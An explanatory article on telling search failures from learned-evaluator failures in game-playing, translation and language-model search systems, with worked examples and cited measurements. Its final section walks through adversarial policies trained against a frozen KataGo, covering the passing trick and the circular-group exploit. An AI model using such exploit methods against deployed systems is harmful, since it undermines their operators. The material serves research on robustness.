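# Search or evaluator: finding the source of failures in systems that search over a learned evaluation function

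## How a search procedure and a learned evaluator choose an action together

Many AI systems that play games, make plans or solve problems choose each action by combining a *search procedure* with a *learned evaluator*. The search procedure is a hand-written algorithm that decides which options to examine. The learned evaluator is a trained function, today usually a neural network, that scores the positions the search reaches. KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go far above human level, works this way. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beats KataGo by capturing one large ring of its stones. In the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning was typically above 99 percent for most of the game, and often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

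The search may have failed by never examining the moves that led to the capture, or the network may have failed by scoring a doomed group of stones as safe. Each part may also have been only slightly wrong, with the two errors adding up. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what each part contributes to a decision, and a tree with four endpoints can show most of this.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

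In a game tree the root is the current position and each branch is a move. A *leaf* is a point where the search stops looking ahead and calls the evaluator for a score. This small tree comes from Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs:

```
              root: program to move
              /                  \
         move A                  move B
     opponent to move        opponent to move
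        /      \                /      \
       3        6              2        ?
```

Higher scores are better for the program. Minimax, the oldest rule for combining scores, assumes that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program. The opponent's two replies to move A score 3 and 6, so A is worth 3. This is A's *backed-up value*, meaning that it is computed from the leaves below A. The program then plays the move with the larger backed-up value.

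Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same decision as full minimax search while scoring fewer leaves. It keeps two bounds as it searches. Alpha, which starts at minus infinity, is the highest value the program can already guarantee. Beta, which starts at plus infinity, is the lowest value the opponent can already hold it to.

1. The search scores the first reply to A and gets 3. The opponent can hold A to 3, so beta at that node drops to 3.
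2. The second reply scores 6. The opponent would not choose it, so A is worth 3, and alpha at the root rises to 3.
3. The first reply to B scores 2, so beta at B drops to 2, which is below alpha.
4. The search abandons B. Whatever the fourth leaf would have scored, the opponent can hold B to 2 or less, and A already offers 3.

Skipping one leaf saves little, but the savings grow quickly in larger trees. With w moves per position and a depth of d moves, plain minimax scores w^d leaves. For even d, Plaat gives 2·w^(d/2) − 1 as the smallest number of leaves that can settle the root's value. With ten moves per position and a depth of six moves, minimax scores a million leaves, while alpha-beta scores 1,999 at best. Alpha-beta reaches this minimum only if it tries the strongest move first at each node. Good programs come close, trying the best move first at more than 90 percent of nodes.

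Alpha-beta makes a cut only when it has a proof like the one in step 4. This makes it an *exact search*, meaning that, down to its chosen depth, it returns a move that scores best under its own evaluator. Tournament engines give up some of this guarantee for speed. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists the shortcuts in the 2016 version of the chess engine Stockfish. One assumes that passing the turn would be worse than any real move, and another searches less deeply after moves that seem unpromising. These shortcuts are informed guesses, so an engine that relies on them can miss a move its own evaluator would have ranked first.

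An exact search can still choose the wrong move if the evaluator misscores a leaf. If the evaluator gives 5 to the leaf under B that should score 2, and correctly gives 4 to the fourth leaf, the value backed up to B is 4. A flawless search then chooses B over A.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Alpha-beta examines every move that it cannot rule out. Monte Carlo tree search adds one position to its tree at a time, favoring the moves that have looked good so far. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) divides each round, or *visit*, into three stages. In selection, the search starts at the root and follows the most promising move at each node until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. In expansion, it adds that position and calls the network, which returns a value for the position and a *policy prior*, a first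 guess at which moves are worth trying. In backup, it updates the running average value of every move along the path with the new value and adds one to each move's visit count.

The selection stage holds most of the interest. At each node the search takes the move with the highest total of

Q + c · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average value of the positions the search has evaluated below that move, and P is the policy prior's probability for the move. N is the number of visits to the move, and ΣN is the total for all moves at that node. The constant c sets the weight of exploration; *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced KataGo, uses 1.1. The second term is large for moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as a move receives more visits.

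Suppose a node has three moves and 100 visits so far, and values run from 0 (a sure loss) to 1 (a sure win). The square root of 100 is 10, so the second term is 11 · P / (1 + N).

| Move | Q | P | N | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.55 | 0.60 | 70 | 0.093 | 0.643 |
| Y | 0.48 | 0.30 | 25 | 0.127 | 0.607 |
| Z | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.183 | **0.683** |

X has the better average, but the next visit goes to Z because Z's average is based on only five visits. If that visit ends in a leaf worth 0.20, Z's average falls to 0.45 and its total to about 0.61, and the search returns to X. When the *search budget* (the number of visits allowed per decision) runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most visits, which here is X.

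The position could also have a fourth legal move with a prior of one in a thousand. KataGo's published settings start an unvisited move at the average value of its parent position minus a penalty of up to 0.2, so this move starts at roughly 0.33, with an exploration bonus of 0.011. If the other moves' averages hold, the search will not try it even once in ten thousand visits. If it is the winning move, the search will miss it because the network gave it too low a prior, even though the search code has no bug. During training, Wu counters this by mixing random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of one quarter, so that self-play sometimes tries moves with very low priors.

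Averaging also treats evaluator errors differently from minimax. In the four-leaf tree, one visit to each reply gives move A an average of 4.5 (leaving out the score of A itself, which a real program would include). With more visits, the selection rule favours the reply worth 3, because that reply is better for the opponent. After nine visits to that reply and one to the other, the average is 3.3. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that in two-player games the method converges to the minimax value only as the number of visits approaches infinity, whereas DeepMind's game programs used 800 visits per move in training.

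Silver and colleagues suggest averaging as an explanation for the success of AlphaZero, their program for chess, shogi and Go. A neural network makes spurious errors, and alpha-beta passes the largest of them up to the root, whereas averaging over many positions lets them cancel. They did not test this explanation separately. The errors also cancel only if some are too high and others too low. If all the leaves below a position contain a shape that the network always misjudges in the same way, they share the same error, and averaging does not remove it.

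### What the evaluator learns to predict

An evaluator's score means whatever its developers trained it to predict, and this varies a good deal between systems.

AlphaZero learns from games against itself. When a game ends, the program labels each position in it with the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and training adjusts the network's value v to reduce the squared difference (z − v)². The value therefore predicts how games between copies of the program turn out from that position, which need not match the result under perfect play. KataGo's network also predicts the winner, but each game supplies only one noisy win-or-loss label, so Wu also trains it to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board. These extra targets help training locate the network's misjudgements on the board.

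The policy prior in these programs is trained to match the search's visit counts, so the search produces the training data for the network that later guides it. If a kind of position never comes up in self-play, the network gets no training data from it, and the search gets no guidance learned from it.

Stockfish takes a different approach. Its developers added a small, fast network in August 2020, and Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that it learns from the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. The network evaluates a position once to approximate the score that an engine would reach by searching ahead. It also learns any systematic errors in those deeper scores.

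In language-model tree search, the "positions" are partial answers to a question. A language model, the *generator*, proposes possible next steps, and a *verifier* scores them. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verifiers by what they score. A *process reward model* scores the intermediate reasoning steps, while an *outcome reward model* scores only finished answers. Some systems have the generator grade its own work, and some programs for writing code run the candidate against tests, so their evaluator may not be learned.

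### Which parts are learned

Besides the search procedure and the evaluator, these systems usually have a third part, either a policy prior or a generator, that suggests what to examine. A fourth part determines what follows from an action. In chess and Go, the rules of the game determine this exactly. MuZero, built by Schrittwieser and colleagues, replaces the rules inside its search with a *learned dynamics model*, a network that predicts the consequences of each action.

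| System | Search procedure | Evaluator | Prior or generator | What follows from an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | hand-written (alpha-beta) | learned since 2020 | hand-written move ordering | hand-written rules |
| KataGo | hand-written (Monte Carlo) | learned | learned | hand-written rules |
| MuZero | hand-written (Monte Carlo) | learned | learned | learned |
| Language-model tree search | hand-written (several kinds) | usually learned | learned | usually just the text with a step added |

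Only the first column is hand-written in every row. The last row is the least precise because it covers dozens of systems. Wei and colleagues describe most of these systems as deterministic, because adding a step to a text yields exactly one new text. However, at least one well-known method also has the language model predict the next state.

### From Shannon to AlphaGo

Computer chess has combined search with an evaluation function from the start. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that a full calculation from the opening position would have to cover about 10^120 variations, and proposed looking a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions instead. The scoring formula gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracted half a point for each weak pawn and added a tenth of a point for each legal move.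 Shannon called the smaller weights a rough estimate. Minimax then used the scores to choose a move. The paper also sketched a selective "type B" search that would follow only plausible variations (quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Type B Strategy*). In Go programs, the policy prior now makes that selection.

Shannon saw from the start that the search and the evaluation formula could fail together. If White captures a queen and the search stops there, the formula scores White as a queen ahead, although Black is about to recapture. The formula is sound for quiet positions and the search ran as specified, but the search stopped at a position the formula was never meant to score. Chess engines have long used an extra search that plays out pending captures before scoring.

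*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a checkers program with a learned evaluator, written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. The program scored positions with a weighted sum of 16 features, drawn from a list of 38, plus a fixed term for the balance of pieces. After each move, it compared the score it had first given a position with the backed-up score it obtained later by looking ahead, and adjusted the weights to reduce the difference. Samuel wrote that when the later score was lower, either the first evaluation had been wrong or the program had chosen a bad move. The procedure could not distinguish between these causes, so it adjusted the evaluator in both cases.

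The 1967 sequel, Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, made full use of alpha-beta and replaced the weighted sum with lookup tables. Samuel's *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, a draft epilogue in a computer file from 1980, reports that the tables did not fulfil the hopes for them. Even players below master level had found ways to lead the program into positions that it played very badly. Samuel concluded that the search techniques needed "little or no revision" and that the learning was at fault. This was an experienced designer's judgement in hindsight, not supported by an experiment, but the pattern closely resembles KataGo's trouble.

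For decades afterwards, the strongest chess programs still used hand-tuned evaluators. One of them, Deep Blue, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. That approach worked poorly in Go. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, at first estimated a leaf's value by playing random moves to the end of the game, without an evaluator in the sense used here. DeepMind's AlphaGo added learned networks to the search, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In its successors, the network's value has replaced the random playouts entirely, as *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) explains for MuZero.

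### Why the split looks useful

A search procedure is source code, so a programmer can read it, prove things about it, log each position it visits and replay a decision step by step. Programmers could also inspect Shannon's scoring formula, and anyone who disagreed with its value for a rook could find the 5 and change it. KataGo's network at the end of its 2019 training run had 20 blocks of layers with 256 channels each, and it contains no line that defines what makes a group of stones safe. This difference raises the hope that engineers could verify the search by reading its code, run experiments only on the network, and know after a failure which of the two to repair.

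Plaat would dispute part of this, and calls learned evaluators easier to debug than hand-built ones. In a large hand-tuned evaluator, the position that triggers a bad decision can be hard to find, and a repair for one phase of the game may damage play in another. That is a fair complaint about the old chess engines, whose teams spent years on such tuning. But the hope above depends on being able to read the evaluator, and being able to retrain a network doesn't make it readable.

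A more serious difficulty is that the code specifies how a Monte Carlo search chooses positions to visit, but doesn't by itself determine which ones it will visit. That depends on the Q and P of every node the search passes, and those numbers come from the network, hundreds of times per decision. Someone who had read all the search code still couldn't tell, without running the network, that the search would ignore the one-in-a-thousand move.

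## Telling a search error from an evaluator error

The network steers the search, but an investigator can still divide the loss from a bad decision between the two. This requires each option's *true value* V, which is how good it is by the standard the system should serve, and the score S that the evaluator gives it. In most real systems nobody knows the true values, so the best measurements come from a few domains where researchers can compute or approximate them.

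Three options matter in any decision: the best one, which has the highest true value; the *evaluator's favourite*, which has the highest score; and the one the system chose. An *evaluator error* occurs when the evaluator scores a worse option above a better one. A *search error* occurs when the search returns something other than the favourite. The loss from the decision is then

V(best) − V(chosen) = [V(best) − V(favourite)] + [V(favourite) − V(chosen)]

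The equation always holds, because V(favourite) cancels. The first bracket is the evaluator's share of the loss, which cannot be negative because no option beats the best one. The second bracket is the search's share, which can be negative because a search may miss the favourite and return something better. Either kind of error can be harmless. For example, if the evaluator's only error is to swap the ranks of the two worst options, the first bracket stays at zero.

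Take three options:

| Option | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The evaluator has made one error, scoring B above A. What this costs depends on which options the search examines.

| Options examined | Choice | Total loss | Evaluator's share | Search's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (exact search) | B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A and C | A | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
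| C only | C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

In the second row, a search error hides the evaluator error. The search misses B, which it should have returned, and so picks the best option. A tester who looked only at results would pass this system. The evaluator error would show up when somebody improved the search, and people would probably blame the improvement.

### Blame depends on the order of repair

The third row assigns 0.4 of the loss to the search and 0.3 to the evaluator, based on repairing the search first. An exact search changes the choice from C to B, a gain of 0.4, and correct scores then change it from B to A, a gain of 0.3.

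If we repair the evaluator first, its scores become perfect, but the search still examines only C and returns it, so the gain is zero. Repairing the search then changes the choice from C to A, and the search gets all 0.7 of the blame, although only the order of the repairs has changed.

The *Shapley value*, a rule from cooperative game theory, gives a single split by averaging each part's contribution over every possible order. Here the search gets (0.4 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.55 and the evaluator gets (0.3 + 0) / 2 = 0.15. This divides the credit fairly but is a poor guide to what to fix. An engineer with time for one repair would gain 0.4 by fixing the search and nothing by fixing the evaluator, and neither number appears in the split. In the second row of the table, the split is −0.15 for the search and 0.15 for the evaluator, but the engineer would lose 0.3 by fixing the search alone.

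The example also assumes that correcting the scores leaves the list of examined options unchanged, as it does in a search with a fixed list. In Monte Carlo tree search, the scores determine where the next visit goes, so a corrected evaluator might well have led the search to A. Repairing the evaluator first would then gain the full 0.7, and none of the loss would be attributed to the search. To find out, an investigator has to run both the existing search and an exact one, each with the learned evaluator and with an *oracle*, which supplies true values in place of the evaluator during testing.

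### The favourite changes with depth

Each option above has a single score, but in a game tree a move's backed-up value changes with search depth. An exact search one move deep ranks Shannon's queen capture highest, while an exact search two moves deep includes the recapture and may rank another move highest. Neither result is a search error at its own depth.

If the capture turns out to be a blunder, we can therefore blame either the evaluator for misscoring the leaf or the one-move search for stopping there. Both explanations are right, and the definitions can only decide between them once somebody fixes the depth. At a depth of zero, every failure is an evaluator error. A search that runs to the end of every game never calls the evaluator, so any remaining failure is a search error.

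Search errors are harder to tell from evaluator errors in Monte Carlo tree search, because the search has no fixed depth and the network helps choose the leaves. The closest substitute for an exact search is the same program with a much larger budget, but the move it selects may change several times as the budget grows.

### Exact search in machine translation

Search errors and evaluator errors are easier to tell apart in translation programs, because the score of a finished sentence doesn't depend on how far the search went. A neural translation model assigns a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one), given the source sentence and the translation so far. The score of a finished translation is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so the same model proposes the text and evaluates it.

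The usual search procedure is *beam search*. At each step it extends the partial translations by every possible token and keeps the n highest-scoring results, where n is the beam width. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe, so no program can list them all. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) had already reported that quality fell at large beam widths, and that the best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. But without an exact search, researchers could not count how often beam search missed the translation the model scored highest.

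Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built an exact search that works as follows:

1. Run beam search and keep the score of its result as a lower bound.
2. Extend partial translations one token at a time, going deep before going wide and trying the end-of-sentence marker first.
3. Drop any partial translation whose score falls below the bound.
4. Whenever a finished translation beats the bound, raise the bound to its score.

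Step 3 is as safe as a cut in alpha-beta pruning, because the logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so each added token lowers the score. If the bound is −8.0 and a partial translation already scores −8.3, every completion of it will score lower still. Trying the end marker first often raises the bound early, which allows more cuts.

Stahlberg and Byrne ran this search on 2,169 sentences with an English-to-German translation model. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human reference translation.

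| Search | BLEU | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (width 1) | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Beam search missed the model's favourite for more than half of the sentences, and the translations were good because of it. For 51.8 percent of sentences the favourite was the empty translation, an end marker with nothing before it. This is the search that examined only A and C, at the scale of a working system. Replacing beam search with a flawless search cost 28 BLEU points. (BLEU is a score for a whole test set, so this is only loosely the second bracket of the equation.)

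A beam of width 100 took ten times as long as one of width 10 and still missed the model's highest-scoring translation for 53.6 percent of sentences. Across the four designs that Stahlberg and Byrne tried, the highest-scoring translation was empty for between 25.8 and 51.8 percent of sentences, and the model that translated best had the lowest rate. For sentences above 40 tokens, the highest-scoring translation was nearly always empty.

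Stahlberg and Byrne located the evaluator's error more precisely with further runs. These took longer, so the results cover only the 48.3 percent of sentences on which every search finished in time. When exact search was forced to return a translation of the same length as beam search's, both scored 37.0 BLEU. At a given length, the translation the model scored highest was about as good as the one beam search found, so the evaluator's error was in ranking translations of different lengths. Beam search avoided this error because it never compares partial translations of different lengths. Dividing each model score by the length of the translation, a common remedy, brought the lengths back to normal, but exact search then reached only 36.4 BLEU, below plain beam search.

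### What later work found

Much of the bias toward empty output came from training. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) gives the arithmetic. A 20-word translation that averages −0.40 per word totals −8.0, slightly higher than the empty translation's score of −8.94. At the same average, a 23-word translation totals −9.2, which is lower than the empty translation's score unless that score falls too. *Label smoothing*, a training technique that reserves a little probability for every wrong token, lowers the total for translations of normal length and can push it below the score for the empty translation.

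Yan, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Digging Errors in NMT* that their standard English-to-German model scored the empty translation highest for 64.7 percent of sentences. Training without label smoothing cut this to 34.9 percent. Adding machine translations of the training sentences to the training data cut it from 64.7 to 0.93 percent. Although this last change almost eliminated the evaluator error, it raised the BLEU score under ordinary decoding only from 27.2 to 28.1.

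Yan and colleagues also argue that the top-scoring candidate alone is a poor test of an evaluator. Two models may both rank the empty translation first, while one ranks good translations just below it and the other ranks bad ones there. Yan and colleagues therefore count every wrongly ordered pair of candidates as part of the model's error. They extended exact search to return the ten highest-scoring translations, and found that standard models ranked these ten about as well as chance. Their definition is more useful for predicting what happens when the search changes, because a slightly different search will return one of those other candidates.

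The task matters as well as the training. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, trained networks of the same design to translate and to correct grammar. In translation, even a beam of width 500 failed to find the model's most probable output for more than 20 percent of sentences, and quality peaked at a width of 4 and then dropped sharply. In grammar correction, beams wider than 10 made no search errors, and quality levelled off without falling. Exact search finished within 1,000 calls to the model for nearly all of the grammar sentences but only about half of the translations. They explain that a sentence has many good translations but few good corrections, so in translation the probability is spread over many wordings and each gets very little.

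The same thing happens with large language models. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, used exact search to find the most probable response of LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, to each of 1,000 instructions. The response was empty for 70.7 percent of them. For Alpaca and Guanaco, versions of the model further trained on instructions and answers, the figures were 16 and 7.7 percent. When LLaMA-7B's most probable response was a real answer, the instruction usually had a single factual answer. Preventing the search from returning an empty response exposed another error. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports that 17.2 percent of LLaMA-7B's most probable responses were then the string "\end{code}".

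Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model can make evaluator errors. Suppose a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, and one training example in a trillion is instead one of ten junk strings. A perfectly trained model gives each good abstract a probability of about 8 × 10^−31 and each junk string a probability of 10^−13. The junk strings are therefore its most probable outputs, although sampling would produce one only about once in a trillion draws. This is an evaluator error by the definition used here, because the score ranks junk above good abstracts. More training would not help, because the network has already learned what its developers trained it to learn. The mistake was to use probability as the measure of quality. Yoshida and colleagues do not claim that real models are perfect, and the label-smoothing results show that ordinary training faults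 contribute a good deal. But after finding an evaluator error, an engineer should still check whether the network missed its training target or the target was wrong, because only the first calls for a better-trained network.

Within the narrow range of beam widths that people use in practice, widening the beam has milder and less uniform effects in newer models. *Salute the Classic* (2024) found that wider beams in a translation system built on a language model raised word overlap with the reference but barely changed a measure of meaning. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, tried beam widths from 1 to 7 and found that the best width varied widely across target languages. Wider beams can still do harm. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) tested whether the model Command R answers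 in the language the user asked for when the instructions are in another language. For languages outside the Indo-European family, widening the beam from 1 to 10 lowered the pass rate from 73.9 to 65.6 percent.

### A test for when exact search is impossible

Exact search works in translation because scores only fall as the text grows. Most evaluators lack this property. A weaker test needs only one answer known to be good. The tester scores that answer with the system's own evaluator and compares the result with the score of the answer the system returned.

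If the good answer scores higher than the system's answer, the search made an error by missing it. If the good answer scores lower although it is truly better, the evaluator made an error by ranking the two in the wrong order. In the example with three options, suppose the system returned C and the tester knows about A. A scores 0.7 and C scores 0.3, so the search failed, but the comparison does not show that a better search would have returned B. Each run of the test proves one error without ruling out the other.

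*Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) applied this test to models that correct the output of a speech recogniser, using the true transcript as the good answer. The test found search errors in at most 1 percent of sentences. In far more sentences, the model scored another transcript above the true one. The true rate of search errors may be higher than measured, because the search may also have missed high-scoring candidates other than the true transcript. Even so, a team with these results would be right to work on the model first.

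An engineer can also keep the search and replace only the evaluator, as *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) did with beam search over reasoning steps. Widening the beam from one to four lowered Mistral's performance by 3.9 points when the evaluator used the model's own probabilities, but raised it by 8.9 points when the evaluator was a process reward model.

### Chess endgames as an oracle

Chess positions with seven or fewer pieces are solved. *Endgame tablebases* list the outcome of each one under perfect play, and anyone can download them and use them as an oracle.

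Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared them with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. They tested every position in a selection of three-piece and four-piece endgames where the choice of move affects the result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. A slow win was fine. Haque (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, a master's thesis with the same title, gives fuller counts. Added up over about 20.6 million four-piece positions, the mistakes were:

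| Network | No search | 400 visits | 800 visits | 1,600 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (early in training) | 2,061,880 | 171,936 | 115,659 | 79,991 |
| Strong | 47,581 | 714 | 249 | 89 |

Without search, the program plays the move with the highest policy prior, so the first column tests the prior and the other columns test the prior, the evaluator and the search together.

These counts show how much the order of repair can affect the credit each repair gets in a real program. Training and 1,600 visits of search together remove all but 89 of about 2.06 million mistakes. If search comes first, it removes 96 percent of that total and training removes the other 4 percent. If training comes first, it removes 98 percent and search removes 2 percent. A developer of the search and a developer of the network could therefore each truthfully report that their work had removed nearly all the mistakes.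 Averaging over the two orders splits the credit almost evenly.

Search corrected the strong network's mistakes far more often than it introduced new ones. In the four-piece positions, the prior made 47,581 mistakes, and 89 mistakes remained with 1,600 visits. Haque lists 19 positions where the prior was right and the searches with 400, 800 and 1,600 visits were all wrong, so search introduced more than a fifth of the remaining mistakes. The counts imply that 1,600 visits corrected at least 47,511 mistakes and introduced between 19 and 89, which is at least 500 corrections for each new mistake. In a sample of 830,716 positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen, the error rate fell from 1.86 percent without search to 0.028 percent with 1,600 visits, which leaves about 230 mistakes. In 27 of these positions, the prior was right and all three searches were wrong.

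In one queen endgame from the logs, the prior gave a drawing move a slightly higher probability than the winning one, 0.107 to 0.097. The evaluator scored the position after the winning move at 0.35 and after the drawing move at 0.01, so the search switched to the winning move within a few visits. In a pawn endgame, the prior favored the right move, but the evaluator's scores led the search away from it. The winning line runs through a pawn race in which both sides get a new queen, and the network scored the early positions of that line close to a draw. The search did not reach positions that the network scored above 0.99 until about 2,200 visits, and the program played the winning move from 2,700 visits on.

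Haque and colleagues trace the spoiled moves to the evaluator. As visits accumulate, the prior loses influence and the average of the evaluator's scores determines the move. If those scores are wrong throughout the part of the tree that matters, more visits make the choice worse until the search gets past them. In one of the five-piece positions, the search picks a winning move for its first 36 visits, a drawing move from visit 37 to visit 80,187, and a winning move after that. A tester who compared 20 visits with 1,600 would conclude that searching does harm here, but one who compared 1,600 with 100,000 would conclude that the search had been too short.

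The two kinds of mistake also occur at different distances from checkmate. The network without search erred most at distances that few positions share, even when the win was short. This is consistent with a shortage of training examples, though Haque did not count how often such positions came up in training. With 400 visits, the mistakes in the queen-against-rook endgame occurred only where the win or loss was far away, and rarity no longer mattered. In two other endgames a few mistakes remained close to checkmate, so distance is only a clue to the cause.

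Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, repeated the comparison with a second engine. Using only their networks, Stockfish made mistakes in 3.56 percent of the won positions with a rook against a pawn, and Leela Chess Zero in 1.17 percent. They then gave both engines 400 nodes of search on this set and three other sets of four-piece positions where the engines had differed most. Both made far fewer mistakes, and the gap between them narrowed. Anyone who tested only the complete engines would miss much of the difference between the networks.

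Go has no tablebases of this kind, but a solver exists for endgames that split into separate local fights. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used it to grade KataGo on 22 hard problems from a book on the mathematics of Go. The strong network alone found a correct move in 58.2 percent of them, and a search of 100 visits raised this to 73.6 percent. With larger budgets, the success rate rose further at first and then began to fall.

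One of the problems has a single winning move, and KataGo did not choose it even with more than 200,000 visits. After 25,600 visits, nearly every further visit went to a losing move. Its estimated chance of winning stayed below 40 percent for every candidate, although the side to move can force a win. The search did examine the winning move, but the network may have misscored the positions below it, or the search may have skipped the replies that make it work. Replacing the network's values at the leaves with the solver's would help to separate these explanations, and tablebase values could do the same for the 19 chess positions. Neither Husna and Müller nor Haque and colleagues ran that test.

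## Changing the amount of search: the attacks on Go programs

Few systems have an oracle or an exact search, but nearly all have a search budget that an investigator can change without changing the evaluator. In a *budget sweep*, the investigator gives the program the same position several times, each time with more visits, and notes whether it still makes the mistake. The mistake may disappear, persist or become more common.

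A mistake that disappears with more search can come from either the search or the evaluator. Suppose a program plays a losing move at 1,000 visits and the winning move at 100,000. The smaller search may never have tried the winning move because the move's prior was too low, which is a search error. Or it may have tried the move and reached positions that the evaluator scored far too low, while the larger search continued past them to positions that the evaluator scores correctly. In that case the evaluator is wrong about the earlier positions at both visit counts. An investigator can tell the two cases apart from the log of the smaller search, which lists the visits to the winning move and the scores of the positions below it.

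If a mistake persists at every feasible search budget, more search is not a practical fix. The evaluator may misscore a whole region of the search tree, or the prior may keep the search out of it. A still larger budget might help in either case. In one of the chess endgames in the last section, a sweep that stopped at 80,000 visits would have made a temporary mistake look permanent. If a mistake becomes more common with more search, the evaluator probably overrates some bad options, and a larger search is more likely to find them.

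Research on attacks against KataGo has varied the search budget more thoroughly than work on any other system with a learned evaluator. It includes one failure that disappears as search increases and one that persists.

### Training an opponent against a frozen program

Wang and colleagues took the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022 and froze it, so that it could not learn from its losses. They then trained a much smaller network, the *adversary*, to beat this *victim*. They could run the victim's network on any position but did not use its internal weights, so anyone with a copy of the program could do the same. The training worked like this:

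1. The adversary starts with random weights and plays game after game against the victim.
2. It chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search. At its own turns in the tree it uses its own network, and at the victim's turns it asks the victim's network for a move. It therefore plans against its real opponent and not against a copy of itself.
3. It learns only from the positions where it was to move, because its purpose is to exploit the victim and not to imitate it.
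4. Once it wins often enough, it faces a stronger victim, first a later network from KataGo's training and then the final network with more visits.

As a shortcut in step 2, the adversary usually models the victim as playing straight from its policy prior, without searching. It could simulate the victim's whole search instead, but against a victim with 4,096 visits, each game would take thousands of times more compute.

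### The passing trick

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary took one corner of the board and left some hopeless stones in the large area that the victim controlled. Two human players would agree that those stones were dead and remove them. The computer rules that KataGo used have no such step, and empty points in an area that both colors touch count for neither player. When the victim passed, the adversary passed too and won with its corner.

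Against the victim without search, this worked in 99.9 percent of games, after training that used 0.13 percent as much compute as the victim's. Wang and colleagues examined 250 of the games and found that the victim passed in 247 and lost all of those. After its last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent and predicted a win by about 135 points on average, when it was one move from losing by about 86.

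A little search stopped the attack. With 8 visits the victim lost only 15 percent of games, and with 32 or more the adversary could not exploit it. When the adversary fully simulated the victim's search, it won 88 percent of games at 8 visits but only 8 percent at 16. Search probably helped because two passes end the game, so looking two moves ahead reaches a final position, where the rules determine the score. The evaluator was about as wrong as it could be, so the failure's disappearance with more search does not show that the network was sound.

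Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick with a hand-written rule that let the victim pass only if all its remaining legal moves lay inside territory that was already permanently its own. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched victim, which played normal Go about as well as before. KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already used hand-written code to fix another weakness. Networks misjudge *ladders*, long forced chases across the board, so KataGo has a routine that works them out and passes the result to the network as an input. This kind of repair is possible only if someone has found the fault and can write it down as a rule.

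### Circular groups

When Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched victim, they got a different attack, using about 14 percent of the computing power used to train the victim. In one typical game, the adversary had started by move 20 to build a small group in one quarter of the board that looked dead. The victim surrounded it, forming a chain of stones that closed into a ring. From move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside. Until move 189 the victim could have saved the ring with moves that a person with a few months' experience might find. It played elsewhere until the ring could no longer escape, and the game went on for another 109 moves.

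The victim's estimated chance of winning usually stayed near 100% until shortly before the capture. In some games, its estimate swung wildly before settling on a loss, while the adversary's estimate changed much more slowly.

The sweep over whole games looked like this, with the adversary always using 600 visits and the victim free to pass:

| Victim's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
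|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With the passing rule in place, the adversary won 95.7 percent of games at 4,096 visits. With that many visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. The fall from 97 to 82 percent is too large to be chance, but the gap between 82 and 72 percent could be chance because each row covers only 50 games.

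The adversary is otherwise a very weak player. It ranked as a beginner on a public Go server and lost to a novice on the research team. The attack doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and then, without a computer's help, beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, another strong Go program, at 100,000 visits each.

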